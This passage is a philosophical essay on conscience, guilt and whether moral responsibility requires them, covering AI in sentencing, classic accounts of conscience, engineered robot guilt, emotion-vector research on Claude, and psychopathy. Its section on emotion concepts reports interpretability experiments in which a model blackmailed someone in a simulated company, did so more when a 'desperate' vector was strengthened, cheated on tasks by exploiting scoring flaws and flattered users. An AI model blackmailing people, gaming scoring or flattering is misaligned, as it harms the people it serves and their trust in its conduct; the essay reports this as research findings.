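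### What courts may use now

Algorithms already influence sentencing. Courts in Malaysia have used one that recommends sentences for rape and drug possession, but the judge makes the final decision. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores but barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison an offender or for how long.

The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk any system that helps a court to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. The duties of those who develop such systems include keeping records, testing for accuracy and allowing for human oversight. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The Act's list of banned practices does not mention AI judges, but its preamble says that AI may support judges and must not replace them, and that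 a human must make the final decision.

Guidance for judges is less formal. The US federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 warns against delegating core judicial work to AI, including deciding cases. In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance, revised in 2025, accepts AI for tasks such as summarising documents but advises against using it for legal analysis. It also makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their names. Sparrow and Flenady want a human being to vouch for the machine, and this rule provides one. But the rule alone would not stop Judge Joe, because he puts his name to every sentence.

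## What is conscience, and could a machine have one?

A rule that makes Judge Joe answer for every sentence he signs cannot also make him uneasy about signing them without thinking. If he did feel uneasy, most people would say his conscience was troubling him. Philosophers have long disagreed about what conscience is. Some treat it mainly as reasoning about one's own conduct, which guilt may follow. Others think it is mainly the guilt people feel when they judge their own conduct. An unfeeling machine is much more likely to have a conscience on the first view.

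### Conscience as a verdict

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas separated knowing moral principles from applying them. He thought everyone has a settled grasp of the most basic principles, such as that one should do good and avoid evil, and he called this synderesis. Conscience, for him, is the act of applying such knowledge to a particular case. The reckless pharmacist knows that she must not endanger her patients and notices that the box looks wrong, so she can conclude that she must not hand it over. Afterwards she can conclude in the same way that she did wrong. Aquinas says that conscience may then torment her, but the torment results from the conclusion and plays no part in reaching it.

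People can misapply their principles. Aquinas held that a mistaken conscience still binds, because anyone who defies it chooses what they believe is evil. But obeying it does not excuse them if the mistake was their own fault. A pharmacist who sincerely thinks checking is optional, because she never bothered to read the rules, is still to blame.

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, argued in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) that people use conscience to reflect on their own motives and approve or disapprove of them. He distinguished its authority from its strength. The pharmacist's wish to shorten the queue may overpower her disapproval of hurrying, but that does not give the wish any right to govern her. A program that merely gave patient safety a heavy weight would not have a conscience in Butler's sense, because a large enough reward for speed would outweigh safety. A programmer could make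 safety override every other goal. That would make it stronger than most people's consciences, but Butler would presumably still ask whether the machine recognised any reason to put safety first.

Immanuel Kant, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), described conscience as an inner court in which the same person is both accused and judge. He thought a defendant who tried his own case would always win, so people have to think of the judge as someone else. Kant suggested God, whether or not they can know that God exists. In his account, the pain of condemnation comes after the verdict, and an acquittal brings only relief. But he also thought that a human being with no moral feeling would be morally dead. For Kant, people also judge in conscience whether they have really examined what they are doing. Judge Joe might be right about every sentence and still fail on this point, because he knows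 he has not examined any of them.

### Conscience as a feeling

Adam Smith explained conscience as judging our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. He thought that someone who grew up alone could no more tell whether their conduct was good than whether their face was beautiful, because we first see both through other people's reactions. In his best-known example, a man who is going to lose his little finger tomorrow will not sleep tonight, but he will sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake has killed everyone in China. Yet the same man would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing all those people to save his finger. Smith considered sympathy with strangers too weak to explain this horror. He thought it came from imagining how an impartial spectator would regard a man who did such a thing.

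Feeling is essential to this account because the spectator judges by it. The pharmacist condemns herself when she finds that an impartial spectator would share the husband's resentment. A machine might predict the spectator's reaction accurately, but it could not share the feeling.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill called conscience a pain that people feel when they violate a duty. He thought they acquire it from sympathy, fear, religion and childhood memories, among other things. Sigmund Freud argued in *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930) that children first behave well for fear of losing their parents' love, then internalize their parents' authority as the superego, which punishes them with guilt. He thought people feel guilty even about things they only wanted to do, because they can't hide their wishes from the superego. He also thought the most scrupulous people often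 reproach themselves the most.

On Mill's account, a machine that feels no pain has no conscience, however well it judges itself, whereas for Aquinas it lacks only the pain that usually follows from conscience. Aquinas's account better explains how people can examine their conduct calmly. Mill's explains why we would hesitate to say that someone has a conscience if she noted each of her wrongs but was never troubled by any of them.

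### What guilt does

Psychologists often study guilt through what it leads people to do. In a field experiment published in 1972, Dennis Regan and colleagues had a man ask women in a shopping centre to take his photograph with a camera that did not work. He let some of the women think they had broken it and told others it was not their fault. Soon afterwards, each woman passed another woman whose shopping was falling out of a torn bag. Of those who thought they had broken the camera, 55 per cent told her about the bag, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

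Helping her did nothing for the owner of the camera, so guilt may make people want to put something right even when they cannot repair the harm they did. But the women may simply have wanted to cheer themselves up. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) cites more direct evidence from repeated encounters, an experiment by Ketelaar and Au in which inducing guilt made previously uncooperative players more cooperative.

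Guilt is a painful feeling that one has done wrong, and it prompts people to put things right. But it also disadvantages the person who feels it. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) points out that people who feel guilty apologise, accept punishment, make amends at a loss to themselves and sometimes punish themselves, which makes it puzzling that guilt evolved at all.

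A pharmacist who feels guilty is thinking about what she did, while one who feels ashamed is thinking about what kind of person she is. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, takes this distinction from the psychologist June Tangney and her co-author Ronda Dearing, and adds that embarrassment, unlike guilt, requires an audience. Tangney also found that shame tends to make people hide or blame somebody else, so it is a poor substitute for guilt. Regret is broader than guilt, because people can regret a purchase or a chess move without having wronged anyone. A pharmacist who tries to poison someone and fails may regret her choice of drug without feeling guilty.

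### Huckleberry Finn

A person can feel guilty about an act that wasn't wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses an example from Mark Twain's novel in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974). Huck, a boy from slave-owning Missouri, is helping Jim escape from slavery by raft. As they approach what they think is free territory, Huck begins to feel guilty because he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He feels worse when Jim talks of buying his wife out of slavery and, if necessary, having someone steal their children. Huck sets off in a canoe to report Jim, who calls after him that he is the best friend he has ever had. When two men hunting for runaways ask who is on the raft, Huck says that the man is white. Afterwards he feels guilty and thinks he was too weak to do right.

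Huck's conscience fits both Aquinas's and Mill's descriptions. He knows a principle about property, applies it correctly to Jim, reaches a verdict and suffers for it, but the principle is monstrous. Bennett thinks all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in and only sympathy holds him back. He contrasts Huck with the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, who admitted that mass murder strained his men's feelings and praised them for overcoming those feelings. Bennett concludes that people should test their principles against their sympathies. He doesn't conclude that sympathy should always win, since it may leave a mother unable to hold her child still for an injection the child needs.

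The philosopher Nomy Arpaly denies that Huck acts on mere feeling. On her reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself during their journey, and this is a moral reason even though he cannot state it as one. He understands more about morality than he can use when he reasons about what he ought to do. This fits the story well, since Huck never decides that slavery is wrong but cannot treat Jim as property.

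Either reading is a warning about a conscience that only reasons from principles other people have supplied. A machine that had learned its principles from Huck's neighbours would have handed Jim over, with no sympathy to stop it. Today's language models have learned from a much wider range of writers, including abolitionists and Twain, but this helps only with mistakes that some of those writers had already noticed.

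### Engineered guilt

Some engineers have tried to build guilt, one part of conscience, on its own. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, describe a prototype that uses guilt to change a robot's behavior while it operates, and illustrate it with military robots. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, argue that robots that care for children and elderly people also need to meet moral standards.

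The robot estimates how much damage a weapon will do, then compares the estimate with the actual damage. Barker's *Robotic Guilt* relays a New York Times report that a large enough difference pushes the robot's guilt past a threshold, and the robot stops using the weapon. Different classes of weapon can have different thresholds, so the robot loses options as its guilt rises. A pharmacy robot could work the same way. If it caused more harm than expected, it might lose permission to dispense opioids, and later to dispense anything, until somebody inspected it.

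This would be a sensible safety device, but its guilt variable measures bad surprises rather than wrongdoing. The pharmacist who kills on purpose gets the result she expected, so her guilt would stay at zero. Guilt would rise sharply for the pharmacist whose supplier put the wrong tablets in a correctly labelled box. Arkin's design relies on a separate component, the ethical governor, to forbid wrongful attacks before they happen. The adaptor therefore does not have to recognise wrongs, but as a result it does little of what guilt does in people.

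In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley argues that any robot working among people will make mistakes and need to learn from their criticism. He proposes a form of machine guilt with three components: a representation of having done the wrong thing, a representation of how serious it was, and a mechanism by which these change how the robot values its possible actions. In his main example, taken from Sparrow, a military aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. After criticism from the relevant personnel, machine guilt would make it value such attacks less. Cogley thinks none of this requires pain or consciousness, and says such robots are a long way off.

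Much of his description also fits ordinary machine learning. A spam filter changes its behaviour when a user marks a message as not spam, and nobody thinks it feels guilty or has a conscience. The robot is supposed to differ because it represents its act as morally wrong, so the proposal depends on the robot already having moral concepts. The three components would also make the aircraft behave better next time, but they include nothing that would move it to make amends to the dead soldiers' families. Cogley recognises that the robot would need criteria for responding to criticism. Without them, the people around it could make it feel guilty about helping Jim.

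### Why guilt has to cost something

Game theorists have a possible explanation of why guilt leads people to make sacrifices. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. They play repeatedly without knowing when the game will end. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever unless the offender accepts a penalty.

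Now suppose one of them defects by mistake with ten rounds left. If she gives up no points, both players defect in every remaining round and she earns 10 points. If guilt makes her give up 4 points as a penalty, both return to cooperating and she earns 30 − 4 = 26. A cheat who deliberately defected in every round and took the penalty each time would earn 5 − 4 = 1 point a round, less than the 3 he could earn by cooperating. With no penalty, he would earn 5 points a round, and forgiving him would be foolish. With these invented figures, guilt supports cooperation if the penalty is more than 2 points, so that cheats cannot profit by faking guilt, and less than 20, so that a player who defects by mistake still gains by accepting it.

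Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues modelled guilt in 2017 as a count of an agent's defections, with a threshold at which the agent takes a penalty. Agents who took the penalty regardless of their partner's attitude lost out to agents without guilt. Cooperation could spread when agents took it only if a defecting partner did the same. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* calls this conditional guilt social guilt, and treats it as more costly because understanding other agents takes effort. In its simulations, guilt survived a wider range of costs when agents interacted with neighbours in a network, because guilt-prone agents could cluster and protect one another from exploiters.

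The agents in these models feel nothing, so the penalty, not a feeling, stabilises their cooperation. In people, the pain of guilt may help ensure that they bear the penalty. A chatbot that apologises for inventing a reference usually bears none, which is one reason to give its apology little weight. Developers could require it to give up money or computing time after a mistake, but that would penalise the chatbot only if it had some use for them.

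### Emotion concepts in Claude

Arkin and Cogley would build guilt into a machine on purpose. In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotion-like states that had appeared during training without anyone designing them. Williams (2026) describes their method in *Do bots feel bad?*. They had one of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, process short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about it and subtracted the average over the stories about the others. The result is a vector, a list of numbers giving the direction in which that emotion shifts the model's activity.

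The vectors were arranged much as people would arrange the emotions. Their main dimension of variation correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. In a user's message about taking a painkiller for a bad back, changing only the dose from a safe level to a dangerous one shifted the model's state along this dimension.

Sofroniew and colleagues then altered the vectors while the model was working. In a simulated company, the model could blackmail someone who stood in the way of its goals. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that it did so 22 per cent of the time before any change. Strengthening the "desperate" vector while suppressing the "calm" one raised the rate to 72 per cent, and doing the opposite reduced it to zero. Strengthening "desperate" also made the model more likely to cheat on tasks by exploiting flaws in how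 they were scored, and strengthening "loving" made it flatter users more.

These experiments show that the representations affect what the model does. They also suggest how a machine could have moral knowledge without much of what Butler called authority. Presumably the model had the same information about blackmail when it blackmailed 72 per cent of the time as when it never did, but whatever restrained it weakened when the experimenters strengthened its representation of desperation. People also do things in desperation that they know are wrong, but we can usually expect them to feel guilty afterwards.

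Sofroniew and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts and that these representations influence behaviour. They find it useful to say that Claude has functional emotions in its role as the Assistant, the character that answers users, but they do not claim that it feels anything.

### Doing the work of an emotion

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even the term "functional emotions" overstates what Claude has. They think an emotion has to interpret a situation and reorganise how the mind responds to it, though nobody has to feel it. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions, while guilt creates a drive to repair. They grant that Claude does some of the interpreting, but they say its emotion vectors change what it writes without reorganising its processing, and look more like knowledge of what emotion words mean.

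They argue that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain, so finding a consistent vector for fear is a bad sign. This is not very persuasive, because the vectors are averages over many stories and would look consistent even if individual cases varied a great deal. They also say that the model's attention does not narrow and its motives do not shift, but Sofroniew and colleagues' main experiments were not designed to measure either. Williams examines the same research and concludes more cautiously that the researchers did not test whether emotion-like states bias a model's attention, memory or judgement.

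Williams asks whether models have functional valence, meaning states that function like pleasant and unpleasant feelings. He agrees that the vectors meet some minimal conditions. They distinguish positive from negative, vary in strength, and become active without anyone asking the model how it feels. But an unpleasant state should also push the model to avoid or end whatever causes it, and the evidence for this is weaker. Strengthening the "happy" vector and strengthening the "sad" vector both reduced blackmail, so the unpleasantness of an emotion does not seem to have driven the behavior.

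Some other research Williams reviews comes closer to what guilt does. Han and colleagues trained a small language model to find its way through a maze with good and bad squares. They found a direction in its internal activity that separated success from failure, including on unrelated maths problems. Pushing the model towards failure made it less confident and sometimes trapped it in a loop of announcing that it had made a mistake. This state tracks how well the model is achieving its goals, so although it looks a little like an uneasy conscience, it resembles regret more than guilt. The pharmacist who meant to kill a customer and failed would be in the same state.

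In another study, Ren and colleagues gave models a way to end a conversation. The models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they would report as making them less happy, though some did so much more consistently than others. Williams points out that the models may have learned which topics are inappropriate. That would make them both more likely to leave and more likely to report being sad, with no unpleasant state connecting the two.

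### Whose guilt?

Guilt must be about something one did oneself. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses the same emotion representations for the Assistant, the user and characters in stories. Williams thinks these representations lack "mineness" and may be closer to beliefs about what somebody is feeling. A novelist needs such beliefs to write a guilty character, but she can have them without feeling guilty. In Kant's inner court, too, the judge must recognise the accused as himself.

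This evidence is not conclusive, because human brains probably also use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and for other people's, and whatever makes an emotion the model's own might lie outside the vectors. Some philosophers argue that any mental states belong to the character a model produces, not to the model. If so, the Assistant's guilt could be its own even if another character would feel differently. Williams leans towards calling this guilt role-play, partly because a model seems to have an explicit internal representation of the character it is playing, and people's personalities do not usually seem to work that way.

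Zare argues that an emotion belongs to an agent, and can form part of its character, only if three further conditions hold. The agent must have something of its own at stake, a history that goes on affecting it, and a model of itself that connects that history to lasting values. A robot with a low battery has something at stake because it will stop when the battery runs out, but a language model can process a sentence about a low battery and then ignore it. Zare accepts that a system working through text could also have something at stake if its internal states constrained it as firmly as the battery constrains the robot.

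A history is especially important for guilt. Developers can give a chatbot access to a log of its earlier conversations, but Zare thinks retrieving a record of a mistake is different from being changed by having made it. One test is whether the system distinguishes harms it caused from harms it only read about, and whether its later choices change without a reminder in the prompt. Zare also cites research in which the values that models expressed became less stable as conversations grew longer. A person whose values shifted that easily might feel guilty about an act and soon stop regretting it.

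### What a model has so far

Language models come closest to having a conscience in Aquinas's sense, because they can state moral principles and apply them to cases, including their own answers. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticises it using a list of principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. If the model's verdicts count as judgements, it is judging its own output, and those judgements affect what it does later.

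Models are much further from having the sort of conscience that could trouble Judge Joe. A model that starts each conversation with no record of the last one cannot stay troubled by what it did, or make amends a week later without a reminder. Memory would supply that record, but most chatbots would still have nothing of their own to lose. None of the evidence Williams reviews shows a model treating its own wrongs differently from other people's.

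Researchers could already test whether an artificial agent has a functional form of guilt. They could let it harm a customer through its own carelessness, show it an identical mistake by another agent, and see whether it spends more of its budget repairing the harm it caused. They could also check whether it stops trying to help once someone else has repaired the harm, and whether suppressing the internal state that appeared after its mistake stops it from making amends. An agent that passed would have a functional form of guilt, but this would not show that the guilt was painful. There is no generally accepted test for that pain, so on Mill's account of conscience, whether the agent has one remains an open question.

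## Must a wrongdoer have a conscience to be morally responsible?

A pharmacist who kills a patient on purpose and cannot feel guilt has no conscience in Mill's sense, because she will feel no pain at having done wrong. She may still have one in Aquinas's sense, if she can apply the rule against murder to herself and conclude that she broke it. So the claim that responsibility requires a conscience could mean that wrongdoers must be able to judge their own conduct by moral standards, or that they must also be able to feel guilt about it.

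People often say that a man "has no conscience" when he has one and ignores it. The reckless pharmacist suspected that she should check the box and pushed the thought aside, which is why people blame her. Other wrongdoers have a conscience that is mistaken. Carlsson's *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt* discusses Gideon Rosen's example of a Hittite lord who beats his slaves when everyone takes slavery for granted. Rosen thinks the lord is not to blame for an error he could hardly have avoided. If Rosen is right, the lord has an excuse for beating his slaves, but he is still responsible if he cheats his neighbour. An exemption is plausible only for someone who has no conscience at all and could not acquire one by paying attention or learning more.

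Philosophers usually test whether responsibility requires a conscience by considering an idealised psychopath, who reasons and plans normally but cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. Real people who score high on Hare's checklist may not fit this description, and the evidence that they misjudge moral wrongs is weak. In *Psychopathy*, Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan (2018) report that most philosophers used to think psychopaths were not accountable, but that newer studies have led some to doubt this. The idealised case is still useful for working out what responsibility requires, even if few people match it.

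### Blame as a demand

Strawson thought that resentment is based on a demand for due regard. Gary Watson concluded that blaming someone is a way of addressing them, which makes sense only if they can understand the demand as a moral one. Suppose the victim's husband tells the pharmacist that she had no right to do what she did. If she can understand this only as a sign that an angry man may cause trouble for her, she has not understood his words as blame. R. Jay Wallace adds that it is unfair to hold people to demands whose basis they cannot grasp.

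Matthew Talbert has replied that blame can be worthwhile even if the wrongdoer will never take it in. Victims who protest against a committed racist or a psychopath affirm their own standing, which may matter to them and to others who have suffered in the same way. Carlsson points out that this gives victims a reason to speak but doesn't show that the wrongdoer deserves to hear their protest.

Watson and Wallace argue that moral responsibility requires understanding, but their arguments don't obviously show that it requires feeling too. On Wallace's theory, holding people responsible involves moral emotions, but being responsible requires only the ability to grasp moral reasons and act on them. Someone without moral emotions could then be fully responsible yet unable to hold anyone responsible, including herself. Russell (2004), in *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense*, finds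 this puzzling and proposes that a responsible agent must be able to both feel and understand moral sentiments.

Russell compares Jack, who has no moral sentiments, with Jill, who cannot feel fear. Jill is intelligent and can identify dangerous situations and predict how frightened people will behave, but danger does not catch her attention as it does other people's. Jack likewise knows the moral rules and what happens to people who break them. He can try to avoid punishment and unpopularity, but he can never come to blame himself as others blame him. For most people, accepting blame is part of a feedback loop that teaches them how much a moral consideration matters. Jack has to learn morality without it, so Russell thinks he will be less sensitive to moral reasons. Russell does not class him with infants and animals, but he concludes that people like Jack are not fully responsible.

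The comparison with Jill may work against Russell. If she drove a minibus too fast along a cliff road, knowing the danger, her passengers' families would hardly exempt her because she had never felt afraid. They would say she knew enough to slow down. Russell could answer that Jill presumably cares whether her passengers live, which gives her another motive for driving carefully, whereas Jack cares only about his own advantage. But then it is Jack's indifference to other people that reduces his responsibility, and his inability to feel guilt may be only one sign of that indifference.

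### Blind to other people's claims

The legal scholar Stephen Morse describes psychopaths as "morally colour blind". Antony Duff holds that a psychopath cannot properly understand the nature and quality of his acts, because an act's emotional and moral aspects are as much a part of it as the physical facts. On this view, the pharmacist knows that the drug will stop a man's heart but does not fully know what she is doing.

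Colour blindness may excuse a driver who mistakes a red light for a green one, but not a driver who knows the light is red and goes through it anyway. The pharmacist could have said that killing the patient was wrong, so Morse and Duff need to show both that she could not see the point of calling it wrong and that this excuses her.

David Shoemaker has tried to show something like this. According to Finlay's *The Selves and the Shoemaker* (2011), he argues that psychopaths do not share other people's emotions, so they are insensitive to the reasons those emotions provide, such as a victim's terror. People who are insensitive to such reasons, he argues, are not morally responsible for ignoring them.

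Finlay objects that "insensitive" is ambiguous. It could mean that psychopaths know a victim's terror is a reason to stop but are unmoved by it. Their lack of shared feeling would explain this well, but being unmoved doesn't seem enough to excuse them. It could also mean that they don't realise the terror is a reason. That would be a better excuse, but a lack of shared feeling doesn't explain why they don't realise it, because a person can understand what someone else feels, and why it matters to them, without feeling it too. Finlay thinks Shoemaker should say that psychopaths often fail to understand emotions as well as failing to share them.

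Shoemaker could reply that recognising a reason partly means being moved by it, so someone who isn't moved at all has not recognised it. Finlay answers that psychopaths' moral verdicts would then be much stranger than they are, since psychopaths give other people's welfare no weight in their own decisions. Psychopaths seem to be copying or deferring to other people's verdicts. In correspondence with Finlay, Shoemaker accepted a comparison with people blind from birth, who may know that grass is green but not what green looks like. Finlay agrees that such a deficit might be enough for the argument, but he counts it as a failure to understand emotions.

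The exchange assumes that psychopaths misjudge moral questions roughly as Blair's experiment suggested. If later studies are right that psychopaths mostly do not misjudge them, there is less reason to think they misunderstand other people's claims. Shoemaker would then have to argue that being unmoved by those claims is itself an excuse, which is much harder to defend.

Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, agrees that a lack of concern is no excuse in itself. But he argues that nobody is responsible for failing to act on reasons they cannot recognise as reasons. For example, a man who attacks a stranger under the delusion that the stranger is a hostile alien isn't fully responsible, because his delusion prevents him from responding to the reasons he really has. Baxter thinks psychopaths are similar because they cannot recognise the reasons that come from other people's needs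 and interests. Their emotional deficits leave them unable to see anyone but themselves as valuable.

On this view, a psychopath could still be responsible for ignoring reasons he does recognise, such as those concerning his own health. But the victim's husband resents the pharmacist for failing to act on exactly the reasons that Baxter says a psychopath cannot recognise, not for harming her own prospects.

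Patricia Greenspan's view, which Ramirez describes in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, suggests an objection to Baxter's principle. She points out that everyone has blind spots for certain reasons, such as the needs of people far away, and that these don't excuse us generally. Baxter could reply that ordinary blind spots are not permanent. Other people can confront a selfish man with what he has ignored, and he may change his ways, but nobody can explain to Baxter's psychopath why other people's needs should concern him. This is a good reply if the psychopath's blindness is incurable, but an observer can't easily tell whether someone is unable to see a reason or has never been willing to consider it.

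### What a psychopath can intend

In *Psychopaths and blame*, Neil Levy argues that even if psychopaths know what morality requires, their acts deserve less blame than the same acts by other people because they have less moral content. Following Nomy Arpaly, he holds that an act has more moral content if the agent knows of a moral reason against it and ignores that reason than if the agent never registers it as a moral reason.

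Levy compares a psychopath to an anthropologist living among people whose moral rules she knows but does not accept. The rules matter to her only because they matter to her hosts. Levy thinks a psychopath sees the rules of his own society in a similar way. If he lived among slave owners and didn't bother to help hunt down a fugitive, he would be breaking a rule that everyone around him considered moral, but nobody should condemn him. Levy says that breaking a rule against assault looks the same to him, so nobody should fully condemn him for that either.

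The two situations differ even from the psychopath's point of view, because he knows he is causing pain when he assaults someone, whereas he hurts nobody by leaving the fugitive alone. Levy accepts that a psychopath may know he is causing distress and deliberately ignore it, but says the psychopath doesn't ignore it as a distinctively moral reason. This won't persuade anyone who thinks that knowingly ignoring someone's pain is bad enough to make a person morally responsible.

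Levy's other argument starts from the fact that many psychopaths plan badly. One prisoner said he was going to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of these. Levy suggests that some psychopaths cannot imagine themselves in the past or future well enough to understand what it is to have a life with plans in it. If so, they cannot intend to take such a life away, and killing a person has no more moral content for them than killing an animal has for others.

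Godman and Jefferson (2017), in *On Blaming and Punishing Psychopaths*, reply that Levy would have to show that psychopaths understand harms to themselves no better than harms to others. A prisoner who resents what his sentence has done to his plans understands that kind of harm, and should be able to see that it can happen to others. Levy says that his argument may not cover psychopaths who plan successfully. It would not excuse a pharmacist who had qualified, kept her job for years and then carefully planned a murder.

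### Deserving to feel guilty

Some philosophers connect blameworthiness directly with the feeling of guilt. Randolph Clarke holds that people deserve to feel guilty because they are blameworthy. Carlsson thinks instead that people are blameworthy because they deserve to feel guilty, and that blameworthiness consists in nothing more than deserving this.

Carlsson responds to Pamela Hieronymi and Peter Graham, who think resentment is appropriate whenever it correctly registers ill will or disrespect. In Graham's example, Adam passes a window and sees Sam being tortured. Adam cannot help Sam, but he involuntarily smiles with delight. Graham thinks it is entirely appropriate for Sam to resent him. Carlsson replies that it may still seem unfair to make Adam suffer for a smile he could not control. Carlsson also thinks an account of blameworthiness should explain when we may express blame, which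 can hurt people, and he thinks the mere presence of ill will does not justify hurting anyone. Even a small child or a person with dementia seems able to treat others with disrespect.

Other people's blame may not hurt if the wrongdoer never hears it or doesn't care, but guilt always hurts. On Carlsson's account, calling someone blameworthy therefore means that they deserve the suffering of guilt. He assumes that nobody deserves to suffer for something they couldn't control, and this explains why blame requires control.

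Someone who cannot feel guilt may still be blameworthy, because people can deserve things they cannot receive. A firefighter who died in a rescue may deserve thanks, and a murderer in a permanent coma may deserve a prison sentence. The pharmacist could deserve to feel guilty in the same way. However, Carlsson describes the pain of guilt as the pain of recognising what one has done. If the pharmacist never had the capacity to recognise it, it is harder to see how she could deserve that pain. *Blame, Deserved Guilt, and Harms to Standing* notes that Carlsson applies his account only to accountability, so the killing could be attributable to her even if she does not deserve to feel guilty.

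Amy Sepinwall of the Wharton School argues that it makes no sense to blame corporations. Her argument, set out in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, based on a 2021 interview, is that we can blame only those who can experience guilt, guilt requires feelings, and corporations have none. Suppose a pharmacy chain cut its staff until nobody had time to check boxes, and a patient died. His family could properly blame the executives but, on Sepinwall's view, not the company.

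She thinks the state may still penalise the company to deter wrongdoing, or to damage a project whose senior managers deserve blame. She also argues that forming a political vision requires being able to imagine how other people feel, so corporations should have much less influence over elections.

Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess have argued that corporations can have functional equivalents of guilt. On their view, a company could have such a state if it acknowledged its wrong and its commitments moved it to make amends. Human wrongdoers pose a further problem for Sepinwall's premise. Sepinwall says that we may punish human adults only if they are guilty, not merely for deterrence. If being guilty requires the capacity to feel guilt, the pharmacist who kills on purpose is not blameworthy and nobody may punish her, though the state might still detain her as dangerous. Most people would find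 this much harder to accept than the conclusion about companies. If companies are beyond blame, there may be a better reason than their inability to feel guilt.

### Contempt without conscience

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Talbert deny that a wrongdoer needs a conscience to deserve resentment. In *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, Talbert (2021) imagines two people who each injure you to get something they want, without thinking about whether it is justified. One could have seen that it was wrong if she had stopped to think, while the other, a psychopath, could not. Both knew you would be hurt and did not treat this as a reason to stop. Talbert does not think the first person's unused ability to see the wrong can make it appropriate to resent her but not the psychopath.

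Dana Nelkin replies that failing to respect someone is not the same as disrespecting them. She borrows Watson's example of Psychlops, a simple creature that can judge only whether things are tasty and how to get them. If it eats a man, it in some sense judges that his death does not matter, but it is ferocious rather than malicious. Nelkin doubts that a psychopath can show any more ill will than Psychlops, since neither can see other people's interests as reasons. Talbert answers, with Watson, that human psychopaths weigh many kinds of reasons, live among other people as colleagues and relatives, and can oppose someone's aims just because they are that person's aims. This seems right, at least about malice, because a man who ruins his brother's wedding knowing how much it matters to his brother understands what another person values, which Psychlops cannot do.

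Nelkin's other argument compares cruelty with kindness. Someone with no moral understanding might enjoy watching people have a good time, just as he enjoys car chases, and like being the cause of it. Nelkin says he is not kind, because kindness means doing something for another person's sake. By the same reasoning, a psychopath who enjoys causing pain is not cruel. Talbert grants that we want more than this from people we love, but thinks something like gratitude would still be appropriate. When a stranger who has helped us says it was a pleasure, we may believe him and still appreciate what he did.

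Talbert adds that Nelkin's reasoning may excuse more people than she intends. If cruelty requires a judgement about the victim's moral standing, the wrongdoer may need to have actually understood morality, not just been able to understand it. That would excuse many ordinary people who do wrong without thinking.

Watson's position lies between Talbert's and Nelkin's. He thinks cruelty is attributable to the psychopath who commits it, but that we cannot hold the psychopath accountable for it, because he is incapable of the mutual recognition that moral demands presuppose.

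Ramirez accepts that resentment and indignation are unfair to someone who cannot understand moral reasons, but he thinks hatred, disgust and contempt can still be appropriate. These attitudes respond to the judgement that other people don't matter, which a psychopath can make. He compares the psychopath to an atheist who works on a holy day in a religious community. It would be unfair to condemn her in religious terms, because she cannot appreciate divine reasons, but he thinks her neighbours may still feel contempt for the values her choice expresses.

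Many readers will side with the atheist because they doubt she has any reason to rest that day, whereas a psychopath does have a reason not to hurt people. It is also odd to rule out resentment as unfair but allow hatred, which most people would rather not face. Ramirez could reply that resentment makes a demand the psychopath cannot understand, while contempt demands nothing of him. But then it is less clear that feeling contempt is a way of holding him accountable, as Ramirez says.

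### How much must a wrongdoer grasp?

Much of this dispute is about how well a responsible person must be able to respond to moral reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known account of this ability in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask what a person would do if her way of making decisions stayed the same but her reasons changed. She must be receptive, meaning that she would recognise good reasons in a fairly regular pattern. Someone who would see a £1,000 fine as a reason not to kill, but not a £2,000 fine, would lack such a pattern. She must also be reactive, but this requires only that her decision-making would lead her to act on a good reason to do otherwise in some possible situation.

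The pharmacist who kills on purpose seems to pass both tests. She would probably have recognised a security camera as a reason not to kill, and waited. But Fischer and Ravizza also require her to recognise some moral reasons, and they conclude that certain psychopaths, who recognise none, are not responsible. They also require people to have come to see themselves as fair targets of resentment. Russell takes this to mean that people must be capable of moral feeling. That may not follow, because someone could believe that others were entitled to resent her even if she could not feel guilt.

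Other philosophers think the general ability to reason about what to do is enough for moral responsibility. Litton (2008), in *Responsibility status of the psychopath*, tries to narrow the disagreement by arguing that anyone who can govern herself rationally can also understand moral considerations and act on them. He therefore expects someone who cannot grasp moral reasons to have wider faults in her reasoning, and he thinks research on psychopaths supports this.

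The prisoner with four careers in mind fits Litton's view well. So-called successful psychopaths are harder for him to explain, because they have the personality traits of psychopathy but stay out of prison and sometimes do well in business. Litton could say they are responsible because they grasp moral reasons and disregard them. Jurjako and colleagues report that some philosophers would hold successful psychopaths accountable but perhaps excuse unsuccessful ones.

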